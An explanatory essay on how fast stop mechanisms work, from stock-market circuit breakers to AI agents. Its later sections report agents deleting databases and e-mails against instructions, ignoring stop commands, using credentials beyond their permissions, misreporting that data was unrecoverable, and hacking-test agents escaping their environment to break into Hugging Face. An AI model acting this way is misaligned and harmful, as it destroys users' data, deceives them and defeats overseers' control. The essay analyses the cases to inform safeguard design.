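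The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that quoted prices became much less volatile soon after each reopening, settling at the level of other turbulent days that spring. This does not show that the halts calmed the market, because prices usually calm down after a violent opening anyway, and the group did not compare these mornings with equally violent ones that had no halt. Its members also came from the exchanges that operate the system. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, so the selling continued. This does not mean the halts failed, because they exist to make a fall more orderly, and in March 2020 real bad news was pushing prices down.

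Other published research has found broadly similar results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses records of individual trades and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change around a halt with the change in a comparison group over the same interval. Immediately after reopening, shares were more volatile and the gap between bid and ask prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, and buyers came in, especially for the shares that had fallen most. The researchers conclude that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The exchanges' own trade association also studied the halts and reported in its announcement, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, that returns stabilised afterwards. Both studies cover the same four halts, which occurred within ten days during one crisis. And since a market-wide halt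 stops every American share at once, researchers have no similar group of shares that kept trading.

That October, CME widened the overnight price limit on its share-index futures from 5% to 7%, to match the threshold for shares. It also moved the reopening of those futures after a market-wide halt to five minutes before the shares reopen, so that traders have a current price to go by.

### Do pauses reduce extreme moves or delay them?

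Pauses in single stocks are much more common than market-wide halts and should be easier to study. Moise and Flaherty compared four months under the old trading halts, from December 2012 to April 2013, with two periods under the new price bands, in the summers of 2013 and 2014. Pauses became significantly rarer for large companies' stocks, at about one per 10,000 stocks a day in 2014, but more frequent for smaller companies' stocks, at about one per 250.

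They also used cancelled trades as a rough measure of trades at absurd prices, which the bands were meant to prevent, and found no overall reduction compared with the old halts. This is weak evidence about whether the bands kept out extreme prices, because the data did not separate trades cancelled for a bad price from those cancelled for other reasons, and a comparison of different years also reflects other changes in the market.

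After a pause, prices usually returned to within the band that had applied before it. Moise and Flaherty take this as a sign that a temporary lack of orders, rather than news about the company, had caused many of the pauses. A pause can help then by giving new orders time to arrive. Whether they would have arrived as quickly without it is unknown, as it is for CME's five-second pause.

A badly chosen reference price can cause many false stops. In the 2014 period, shares entered limit states roughly 12,000 times a day, nearly always among smaller companies, compared with 389 times a day in 2025. In their assessment, the exchanges attributed many of the early limit states to unrealistic opening quotes, which they later stopped using as reference prices. That change probably explains much of the drop. Few of these limit states led to a pause, so the 15-second wait had already prevented most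 of the possible disruption.

Brogaard and Roshak (2016), the most relevant of the earlier studies that Moise and Flaherty review, examined the American market from 2009 to 2012. It found that the single-share halts introduced after the Flash Crash reduced extreme price moves but made prices slower to reflect information. This trade-off is plausible because a stop that blocks mistaken trades will also block some well-informed ones.

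Other work in the same review suggests that a pause can be too short. Christie and colleagues (2002) studied Nasdaq halts in 1997 and 1998 and found that volatility and trading costs were higher after five-minute halts than after halts that lasted until the next morning, when trading resumed after a 90-minute preparation period. The longer halts may have involved different news, but the result is consistent with people needing more than five minutes to work out what a share is worth. Jiang and colleagues (2009) found that a halt in one share was associated with wider gaps between bid and ask in related shares. This is a milder form of what happened to funds in August 2015.

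Studies of stock exchanges outside the United States are less favourable. Kim and Rhee (1997) found that daily price limits in Tokyo did not lower volatility and pushed trading into the next day. Those limits stayed fixed all day, whereas the American bands move with the price, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. Some researchers also argue that traders rush to sell when they expect a halt, a danger that became widely known through China's circuit breaker in January 2016.

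The case for price bands is stronger than the case for trading pauses. A band blocks trades at extreme prices, whatever its measured effect on volatility, and it disrupts trading little because trading can continue inside it. The benefit of a pause depends on what people do with the time. In August 2015, many could do little because the prices they needed were missing.

### Overnight trading with a band and no pause

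The newest rules cover the 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. session that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are adding from 6 December 2026. The SEC approved these temporary protections in August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Exchanges will reject trades more than 20% away from a fixed reference price but will not halt trading when a share reaches that limit, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026).

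The overnight limits are based on two reference prices, the official close at 4 p.m. and the last trade of normal size before 7:30 p.m. The upper limit uses the higher of the two and the lower limit uses the lower. If a share closes at $50 and trades at $52 in the evening, its overnight range is $40 to $62.40, so it could fall 23% from its evening price before the band stopped it.

The range stays fixed all night, so it will limit the slow fall that daytime bands let through. But a program that starts selling by mistake at 2 a.m. can push the price down to $40 and keep selling there as long as it finds buyers. No trading pause will interrupt it, and its owner may well be asleep.

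## China's circuit breaker of January 2016: a stop withdrawn after four trading days

A trading halt can change what traders do before it starts, because they can see how close the market is to the threshold. China's exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, and it closed the market early on two of its first four trading days. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) then suspended it.

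### Two thresholds, two percentage points apart

The breaker followed the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5% from the previous day's close, the exchanges halted trading in shares and share-index futures for 15 minutes. They closed the market for the rest of the day if the move reached 7%, or if it reached 5% in the last 15 minutes of trading.

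The exchanges had consulted the public in September 2015, after a summer in which the index lost 45%. They explained their choices in an announcement that Mondo Visione reprinted as *Shanghai Stock Exchange, Shenzhen Stock Exchange, China Financial Futures Exchange Issue Rules* (2015). Most of the investors who responded thought a 30-minute halt was too long, so the exchanges cut it to 15 minutes. Some respondents also warned that the thresholds were low and so close together that the market might hit both in succession. These respondents proposed a single threshold, a wider gap, or thresholds of 6% and 8%.

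The exchanges kept the thresholds at 5% and 7%, citing 11 years of price data. They had little room to raise them, because China already limited each share's daily move to 10%, which in effect limited the index's daily move to 10% too.

### Monday 4 and Thursday 7 January

The times below come mainly from official notices, such as HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) for investors who trade in Shanghai through the Hong Kong exchange. A normal trading day in China lasts 240 minutes, excluding the lunch break.

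| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first halt | Index about 4% down for most of the morning | Index opens 1.7% down at 9:30 |
| Index reaches 5% | 13:12 | 9:42 |
| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 9:57 |
| Index reaches 7% and the market closes | 13:33 | 9:58 |
| Total trading time | About 138 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The breaker itself took time to stop trading. Tang (2016), writing in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, reports the Shanghai exchange's explanation that computers needed time to calculate the index from shares on two exchanges, transmit it and carry out the halt. On Thursday some trades still went through until 9:43:02, when the index was down 5.38%, nearly a fifth of the way from the first threshold to the second. After trading reopened, the last trades came at 9:59:09, with the index down 7.21%. The index fell about three times as fast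 in the two minutes after the reopening as in the 13 minutes before the halt.

On Tuesday, between the two closures, the CSRC defended the breaker, saying that Monday's halts had given investors some time to cool off, according to Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016). By Thursday evening it had decided to suspend the breaker from Friday. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" outweighed the positive, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

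In March the commission's new head, Liu Shiyu, went further and admitted the breaker had worsened the decline. China Daily (2016) reports that he ruled out bringing it back for some years, saying its designers had not fully assessed a market dominated by small investors.

### Why traders sell sooner when a halt is near

The CSRC blamed a "magnet effect", in which a threshold attracts the price. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, traces the idea to Subrahmanyam's 1994 theoretical paper.

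Suppose an investor has to sell 30,000 shares today, perhaps to repay a loan. Without a breaker, the investor would sell in three lots, hours apart, to avoid pushing down the price. But if the index is down 6% and the market closes once the fall reaches 7%, anyone who waits may not be able to sell at all. So the investor sells everything now and accepts a worse price. Other investors do the same, and their sales bring the fall closer to 7%, which makes waiting look riskier to those who have not yet sold.

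Buyers also have a reason to hold back, since the closure would keep them from selling. In China, a separate rule already barred investors from selling shares on the day they bought them.

This works much like a bank run, where it makes sense to withdraw money if everyone else is about to. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe circuit breakers as the standard regulatory tool for containing runs in securities markets, but a poorly understood one. If the magnet effect is real, circuit breakers can also start runs.

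### The model of Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect without assuming that anyone panics. In the basic version of the model, two groups of investors disagree about how well shares will do. The optimists borrow money to hold more shares, and both groups can adjust their holdings at any time while the market is open. Everyone knows that the breaker will close the market for the rest of the period once the price has fallen by a set amount.

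An optimist with $100 who borrows another $100 can hold $200 of shares fairly safely while the market is open, by selling some whenever the price drops. The optimist can't sell during a closure, so a 50% fall in the share price would wipe out the original $100. Optimists therefore want to repay their loans before the market closes. To do so, they have to sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy more only at a lower price.

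The price near the threshold therefore depends on both the news and the chance of a closure. To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose shares are worth 100 if the market stays open but would sell for 10 less at a closure. With a 10% chance of closure, they trade at 99. Bad news then lowers their value by 1 and raises the chance of closure to 40%. The price falls to 99 − 4 = 95, which is a drop of 4 in response to news that lowered the value by 1. Far from the threshold, the same news would hardly change the chance of closure, so the price would fall by about 1.

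The model predicts that near the threshold volatility rises steeply, large falls become more likely relative to large rises, and trading increases. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how the researchers tested these predictions on trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, the American share-index future. All three broadly held as the market approached its nearest threshold. But a market close to a threshold has just fallen a long way, and steep falls tend to bring heavy, volatile trading even without a breaker, which makes the test weaker evidence for the magnet effect.

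In the model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023). The effect depends on whether they trade mainly to share risk, which a halt prevents, or out of irrational speculation, which a halt usefully interrupts.

### Evidence from China and elsewhere

Jian and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. In the ten trading days before the breaker began, they found 13 sudden price jumps in CSI 300 futures, about one every 208 minutes. While the breaker was in force, they found 10, about one every 62 minutes.

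They then tested whether price falls, volatility and jumps became more likely as the index's loss approached the 5% threshold. The futures price was no more likely to fall in the next minute, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. But each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in any given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase given the average chance of 1.6%. In a comparison period without a breaker, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one, distance from the threshold made no significant difference.

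This supports the magnet effect only weakly, because it rests on ten jumps in four days and the result for one of the three futures contracts was not statistically significant. The researchers also excluded data from after each day's first halt, so their findings do not cover the rush from 5% to 7%. Other researchers, also using intraday prices, rejected the criticism that the breaker had a magnet effect.

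Results from other countries are mixed too:

- The World Federation of Exchanges found that American traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, which is the opposite of a rush to sell.
- Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. Prices accelerated towards the threshold, as the theory predicts, but in most cases trading volume fell.
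- For limits on the price of a single share or contract, *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports no consensus. Researchers found a magnet effect in Korean shares, for example, but a tendency to reverse in US Treasury bond futures.

Some of this disagreement may come from the different lengths of the halts. An American trader near the 7% threshold in March 2020 risked a 15-minute wait, while a Chinese trader at 9:57 on 7 January risked being unable to sell until the next morning. A stronger magnet effect in China would therefore not be surprising.

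### Did bad news cause the selling?

Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news came out while the breaker was in force, but newspapers reported several other reasons to sell. On Monday a survey showed that manufacturing was shrinking. A six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was also about to expire, and they were rumoured to be planning to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, which the CSRC denied. On Thursday the central bank set the yuan's guidance rate at its weakest since March 2011, according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. Li (2016), in *A股再度熔断 “心结”待解价值渐显*, also cites falling oil prices and share markets abroad.

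Bad news can explain why the index fell 5%. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) points out that it had moved that far on 20 days between June and early September 2015, when China had no breaker. On Monday the index spent most of the morning about one percentage point above the first threshold without being drawn to it.

The last six minutes of Monday's trading are harder to explain this way, since the morning's news was hours old. According to a note by the UBS analyst Gao Ting, published by cnyes (2016), those minutes accounted for 11% of the day's turnover in CSI 300 shares. That is about 2.7 times the average rate earlier in the day. Heavy trading alone would not prove that people were rushing to beat the closure, because orders had built up during the 15-minute halt. But those orders should have traded mostly at the reopening, and Bloomberg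 reports that turnover peaked in the final minute before the market closed. Traders trying to sell before the index's fall reached 7% would produce this pattern.

A strategist told Bloomberg after Monday's closure that investors had panicked because the breaker was unfamiliar. By Thursday they had seen it work once, yet the index fell from its reopening level to the 7% threshold in under two minutes, compared with six on Monday. Thursday's news may have been worse, but experience clearly hadn't calmed investors. Bad news probably brought the index to the first threshold, and fear of the second then caused much of the further fall.

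The small gap between the thresholds, two percentage points compared with at least six in the United States, made that fear reasonable. On half of the 20 days in the summer of 2015 when the index moved 5%, it went on to move more than 7%. An investor who remembered this would have put the chance of a closure at about one in two when the first halt began, and then had 15 minutes to think and prepare a sell order. For many investors, it was sensible to try to sell first.

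### Early stops and false stops

A lower threshold shortens stop latency, because a falling market reaches it sooner. It also halts trading during more falls that are merely a response to bad news. With its 5% threshold, China's breaker would have halted trading on nearly a third of days in the summer of 2015.

Suppose that on any trading day there is a 0.4% chance of a breakdown, such as a runaway program, which does 10 million dollars of harm for each percentage point the market falls before a halt. There is also a 3.2% chance that real news moves the market by at least 5%, including a 0.4% chance that it moves it by at least 8%. A halt on one of those days is a false stop and costs 20 million. Over a year of 250 trading days, this gives one breakdown, eight moves of at least 5% on real news and one of at least 8%:

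| Expected yearly cost (dollars) | Halt at 5% | Halt at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the halt in a breakdown | 50 million | 80 million |
| False stops | 8 × 20 = 160 million | 1 × 20 = 20 million |
| Total | 210 million | 100 million |

The lower threshold saves 30 million in the breakdown but adds seven false stops, so it is worth having only if a false stop costs less than about 4.3 million. If a magnet effect also turned four 4% falls a year into halts at the 5% threshold, that would add another 80 million to the cost.

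The answer changes if the harm compounds. If the harm is still 50 million at 5% but doubles with each further percentage point, it reaches 400 million at 8%. The higher threshold then costs 420 million a year in total, and the lower one is better even with its four extra false stops.

The Chinese exchanges combined a low threshold with a stop far longer than CME's five-second pause. On 7 January the breaker cancelled about 225 of the day's 240 minutes of trading, both for people with good reasons to trade and for those who were panicking.

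Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that regulators should set thresholds according to a market's normal volatility, which would make them wider in China than in the United States. He would also look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020 and thinks the American market would probably have been fine without the halts. *Breaking news*, a paper on E-mini futures, finds that prices mostly overshoot when news breaks, which is an argument for pausing, but it also warns that simple breakers keep real news out of prices. Signs of disorder might distinguish overshooting from real news better than price alone does, but they are harder for traders to predict and for officials to apply in seconds.

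The Chinese exchanges could have used a simpler design, keeping their 10% limit on individual shares and the 15-minute halt at 5% but dropping the market closure at 7%, much as the respondents who wanted a single threshold had suggested. Traders returning from the halt would then not have faced a second threshold that could close the market before they sold.

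## AI agents that deleted data before anyone could stop them, 2025 and 2026

Deleted data may be gone for good, whereas a firm that buys shares by mistake can sell them again, usually at a loss. An AI agent can delete all of a company's records with one short command. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted data against its user's instructions, and the people affected published first-hand accounts. Only one of those people had a chance to intervene while the agent was still deleting.

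### Replit: a loss discovered afterwards

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes software from instructions in ordinary language. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and according to SaaStr he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the app's database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

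It could do so because Replit then used a single database for both testing and the live app, which programmers call "production". Lemkin's team had never imagined this.

Nobody published a measurement of how long the deletion took. Fortune (2025) quotes a message from the agent saying it had "destroyed months of work in seconds". This is weak evidence, because a language model composes an explanation of its behaviour afterwards, in answer to a question. Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days, so "months" looks wrong, but seconds would be enough to delete some 2,400 records. He did not try to stop the deletion, and seems to have found out only when he came back to the project. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post about what would follow if Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now".

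The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. He tried it anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide said a rollback also reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data he could recover.

### PocketOS: one request, nine seconds

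PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing. The next day, the company's founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used a token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses and did not realise that it could also be used to delete volumes. Railway's computers deleted the volume, which contained the production database, in response to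 a single request, without asking for confirmation. PocketOS's rules for the agent prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, though he doesn't specify where he starts counting. He contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but could be more than 60 times as long as the deletion took. Switching off the agent after it had sent the request wouldn't have stopped the deletion either, because that ran on another company's computers.

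Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so they appeared to be gone too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

Railway kept further disaster backups at another site, but Crane waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible, at least 12,000 times as long as the deletion took. Railway's chief executive told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Most of the harm to the rental firms came from the wait, and a faster decision to use the disaster backups would have prevented much of it.

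### OpenClaw: deletions that a working stop could have cut short

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an AI agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent, OpenClaw, was open-source software that ran on a computer at her home and took instructions by chat message. It could delete her e-mails as well as read them.

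The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a step called "compaction". Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The agent then issued one command after another to move e-mails to the trash.

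Yue posted a screenshot of her attempts to stop it from her phone, which Willison (2026) describes:

| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | A question about what the agent was doing |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent carried on, so Yue ran to the computer and shut down all its processes there. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. In a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of e-mails. Hundreds is more likely than the entire inbox, since a command in the screenshot excluded recent e-mails and those on a list to keep.

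Knight Capital's staff spent most of their 45 minutes deciding what to do. Yue had decided by 6:01 and spent the rest of her stop latency, at least two minutes, trying to stop the agent. If the agent deleted e-mails at a steady pace from 6:00 to 6:04, a stop that worked at 6:01 would have saved three-quarters of the e-mails it deleted. The true pace is unknown, and a single bulk command can trash many e-mails, so the saving could have been much smaller.

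OpenClaw already had a stop command. Readers told Yue that it responded to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware, but none of her messages was just that word. Within days OpenClaw released a version that also recognised "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes do not mention Yue's case, though the timing and wording suggest a connection.

All three of her commands are now on the list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The program still compares the whole message with the list, so by default "Stop deleting my e-mails" would go to the agent as guidance for its next step. Stopping background programs that the agent has started takes a separate command, which, according to the documentation, users should ask the agent to run. That is a poor arrangement when the agent has just ignored the user. A stop button that cuts off the agent and everything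 it has started, without involving the language model, would be safer.

How much a stop button could save depends on how long the deletions take. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At a steady rate, a user who stopped it after 30 seconds would have saved 71% of the files, and after a minute, 42%. In the PocketOS case, no person could have reacted quickly enough to save anything.

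### Preventing a deletion and making it reversible

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced on 20 July 2025, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the company had begun to separate test databases from production ones. The agent can now read the production database but cannot change it, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. This prevents such a deletion even if the agent misinterprets an empty query result or forgets an instruction.

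Railway mainly made deletion reversible. Its website already let users undo the deletion of a volume for 48 hours, but deletion requests that programs sent directly took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to those requests and to the deletion of backups (Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). An agent with the same token could presumably still take a customer's service offline, but the customer could restore it without waiting for Railway's staff.

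The table shows how each kind of safeguard bears on the three incidents:

| Safeguard | Effect | Replit | PocketOS | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test system | Prevents | Missing | Present, but the token also worked on production | Present, but too small to reveal the fault |
| Narrower permissions | Prevents | Read-only access to live data would have been enough | A token for web addresses only would have been enough | Permission to read e-mail but not delete it would have been enough |
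| Delayed deletion or backups | Makes reversible | Rollback worked | Off-site backups worked, after a long wait | Gmail keeps trash for 30 days |
| Confirmation that the software enforces | Prevents, if the person refuses | Missing | Missing | Missing |

A separate test system protects production only if the agent cannot reach production. PocketOS had separated the two, but the agent reached production using a token left in a file.

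Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit tokens to one project or even one environment, but concedes that the website did not make this choice obvious. Even limiting the token to one environment might not have helped. Managing a live service's web addresses requires access to production, and a token limited to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume. Limiting tokens by type of operation, as Crane requests, would therefore be more useful.

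People also work around the separation of test and live databases because it slows them down. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called the separation "a little annoying" during active development and asked how to go back. Another suggested connecting the live app to the test database, which would recreate the conditions of Lemkin's loss.

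People are less likely to resent delayed deletion because it doesn't interrupt normal work, but it only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before staff at many small firms return to work. Replit lets users recover a production database for seven days after a user removes it. Gmail keeps e-mails in the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*, so Yue could have restored hers. It is unclear from reports of her case whether she did.

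Deletion is also easier to delay than most actions. According to a Bloomberg report cited by the Daily Star, the engineer Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages to his contacts. A sender cannot undo a message once people have read it. Even restoring deleted data does not make up for the time without it, as the rental firms found on that Saturday.

### The limits of confirmation

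All three users had given their agents written instructions to ask before doing anything drastic. They believed the agents would have to ask, but the model could lose or disregard those instructions. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". Lemkin's agent broke another code freeze on 20 July, within seconds of his first exchange with it that day.

Modes meant to restrain an agent can also fail. According to Crane, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in its Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

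Crane wants companies like Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message or e-mail. Typing the name is a weak check, because an agent that can send a deletion request can usually also type a name. E-mail is no safer if the agent has access to the inbox, as Yue's did. A prompt on a separate device that the agent cannot reach would meet Crane's condition.

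The person who answers the prompt also has to understand it. The PocketOS agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so someone who knew the agent was working on the test system might well have approved it. They would have been far more likely to refuse if warned that the volume held live customer data.

Confirmation also takes time. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and each answer takes 20 seconds, its user spends 33 minutes a day answering, and the agent waits far longer whenever the user is busy. Goldman describes people who leave agents working overnight. Unless they have switched confirmation off, a request at 2 a.m. stops the work until morning.

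The more often people approve harmless requests, the less carefully they are likely to read the next one. The Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings at once is one example. Yue told a questioner that she had become overconfident because the workflow had worked well on her test inbox for weeks. These two cases do not show how often people approve requests without reading them. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much or check every output and wonder why AI makes more work for them. That matches the two drawbacks of asking for confirmation, but it is one practitioner's impression.

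People may check agents less closely as the agents improve. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, gave Goldman the example of an agent that gets 95% of its steps right. It has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, so checking each step seems worthwhile, but the person checking sees about 19 correct steps for every wrong one. At 99.9% accuracy, they would see 999 correct steps for every wrong one, and few people would still be reading closely.

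It makes sense for companies to ask for confirmation only when a mistake would be permanent. When a user publishes a new version of an app on Replit, Replit flags database changes that could remove live data and waits for the user's approval. Delayed deletion lets companies ask even less often, because an agent can delete ordinary files without permission and a person needs to approve only requests that would skip the delay.

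## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: a stop that came days late

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database finished in seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt it. In July 2026, people had days to interrupt a much larger group of agents but still acted too late. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills when they left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in late May. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face itself had ended the break-in.

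### Nearly eight weeks of warning signs

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that gives many of the times to the minute. The table adds Hugging Face's side of the events (all times are UTC):

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanges messages with other agents and reaches the internet without permission | An internal team sees it, but the July incident leaders remain unaware of the messages |
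| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 4 to 5 July | Agents overload a shared internal service until it fails | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's machines | None |
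| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigate, and start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI blocks new runs of the test and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

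The responders on 27 June worked out that agents in a test called ExploitGym were using the shared service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff still saw no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One plausible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are meant to break into software, so a responder would expect some of their behaviour to look like an attack and would find the alert much less alarming than the same alert during a spreadsheet task.

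On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. Staff shut the service down and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. But they treated the incident mainly as a security fault in one service. They closed the route to administrator control and restarted the tests two days later. During the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the later activity, and its agents soon found another way out. The shutdown had kept agents off the internet for a little over two days.

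By then at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the messages, the team in May and the responders in June. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the messages and their significance. That account says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have". "Should" seems fairer for 27 June, when the responders had the facts. Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in, though. The 5 July shutdown didn't, because OpenAI restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

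### Hugging Face ended the break-in

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company later published its own timeline. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company refers to its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

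By then the break-in had lasted almost 58 hours, most of them over a weekend. Several of Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been part of the problem.

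The agents' speed also made the warnings harder to interpret. Most of their actions failed, and the successful ones were hidden among thousands of failures, according to the extracts from Hugging Face's timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A fast agent can therefore increase the stop latency in the harm formula as well as the harm rate.

Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied the incident for the research organisation METR with access to OpenAI's records, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Many runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that these included the runs of the agents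 coordinating the others, and that the investigators suspect an external process ended them. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day. Many of the attacking agents had therefore already stopped when Hugging Face cut off access, though nobody seems to have ended their runs because of the attack.

The agents did far less damage than their access allowed. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Yet Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, said the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report,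 while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). No control at either company required them to do this.

Some harm remained after the stop. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and rebuild its machines, but it could not undo the agents' download of four private code repositories. To learn which credentials to replace, its staff had to reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked requests containing attack code. They then switched to an open model on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

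### Where the time went

OpenAI's stop latency depends on when one starts counting:

| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|
| 26 May, first successful use of the shared service to reach the internet | 54 days |
| 27 June, security alert | 22 days |
| 8 July, internet access after the rebuild | 11 days 17½ hours |
| 11 July, first secrets taken from Hugging Face | 8 days 13 hours |
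| 19 July, the alert that led to the stop | 5 hours 34 minutes |

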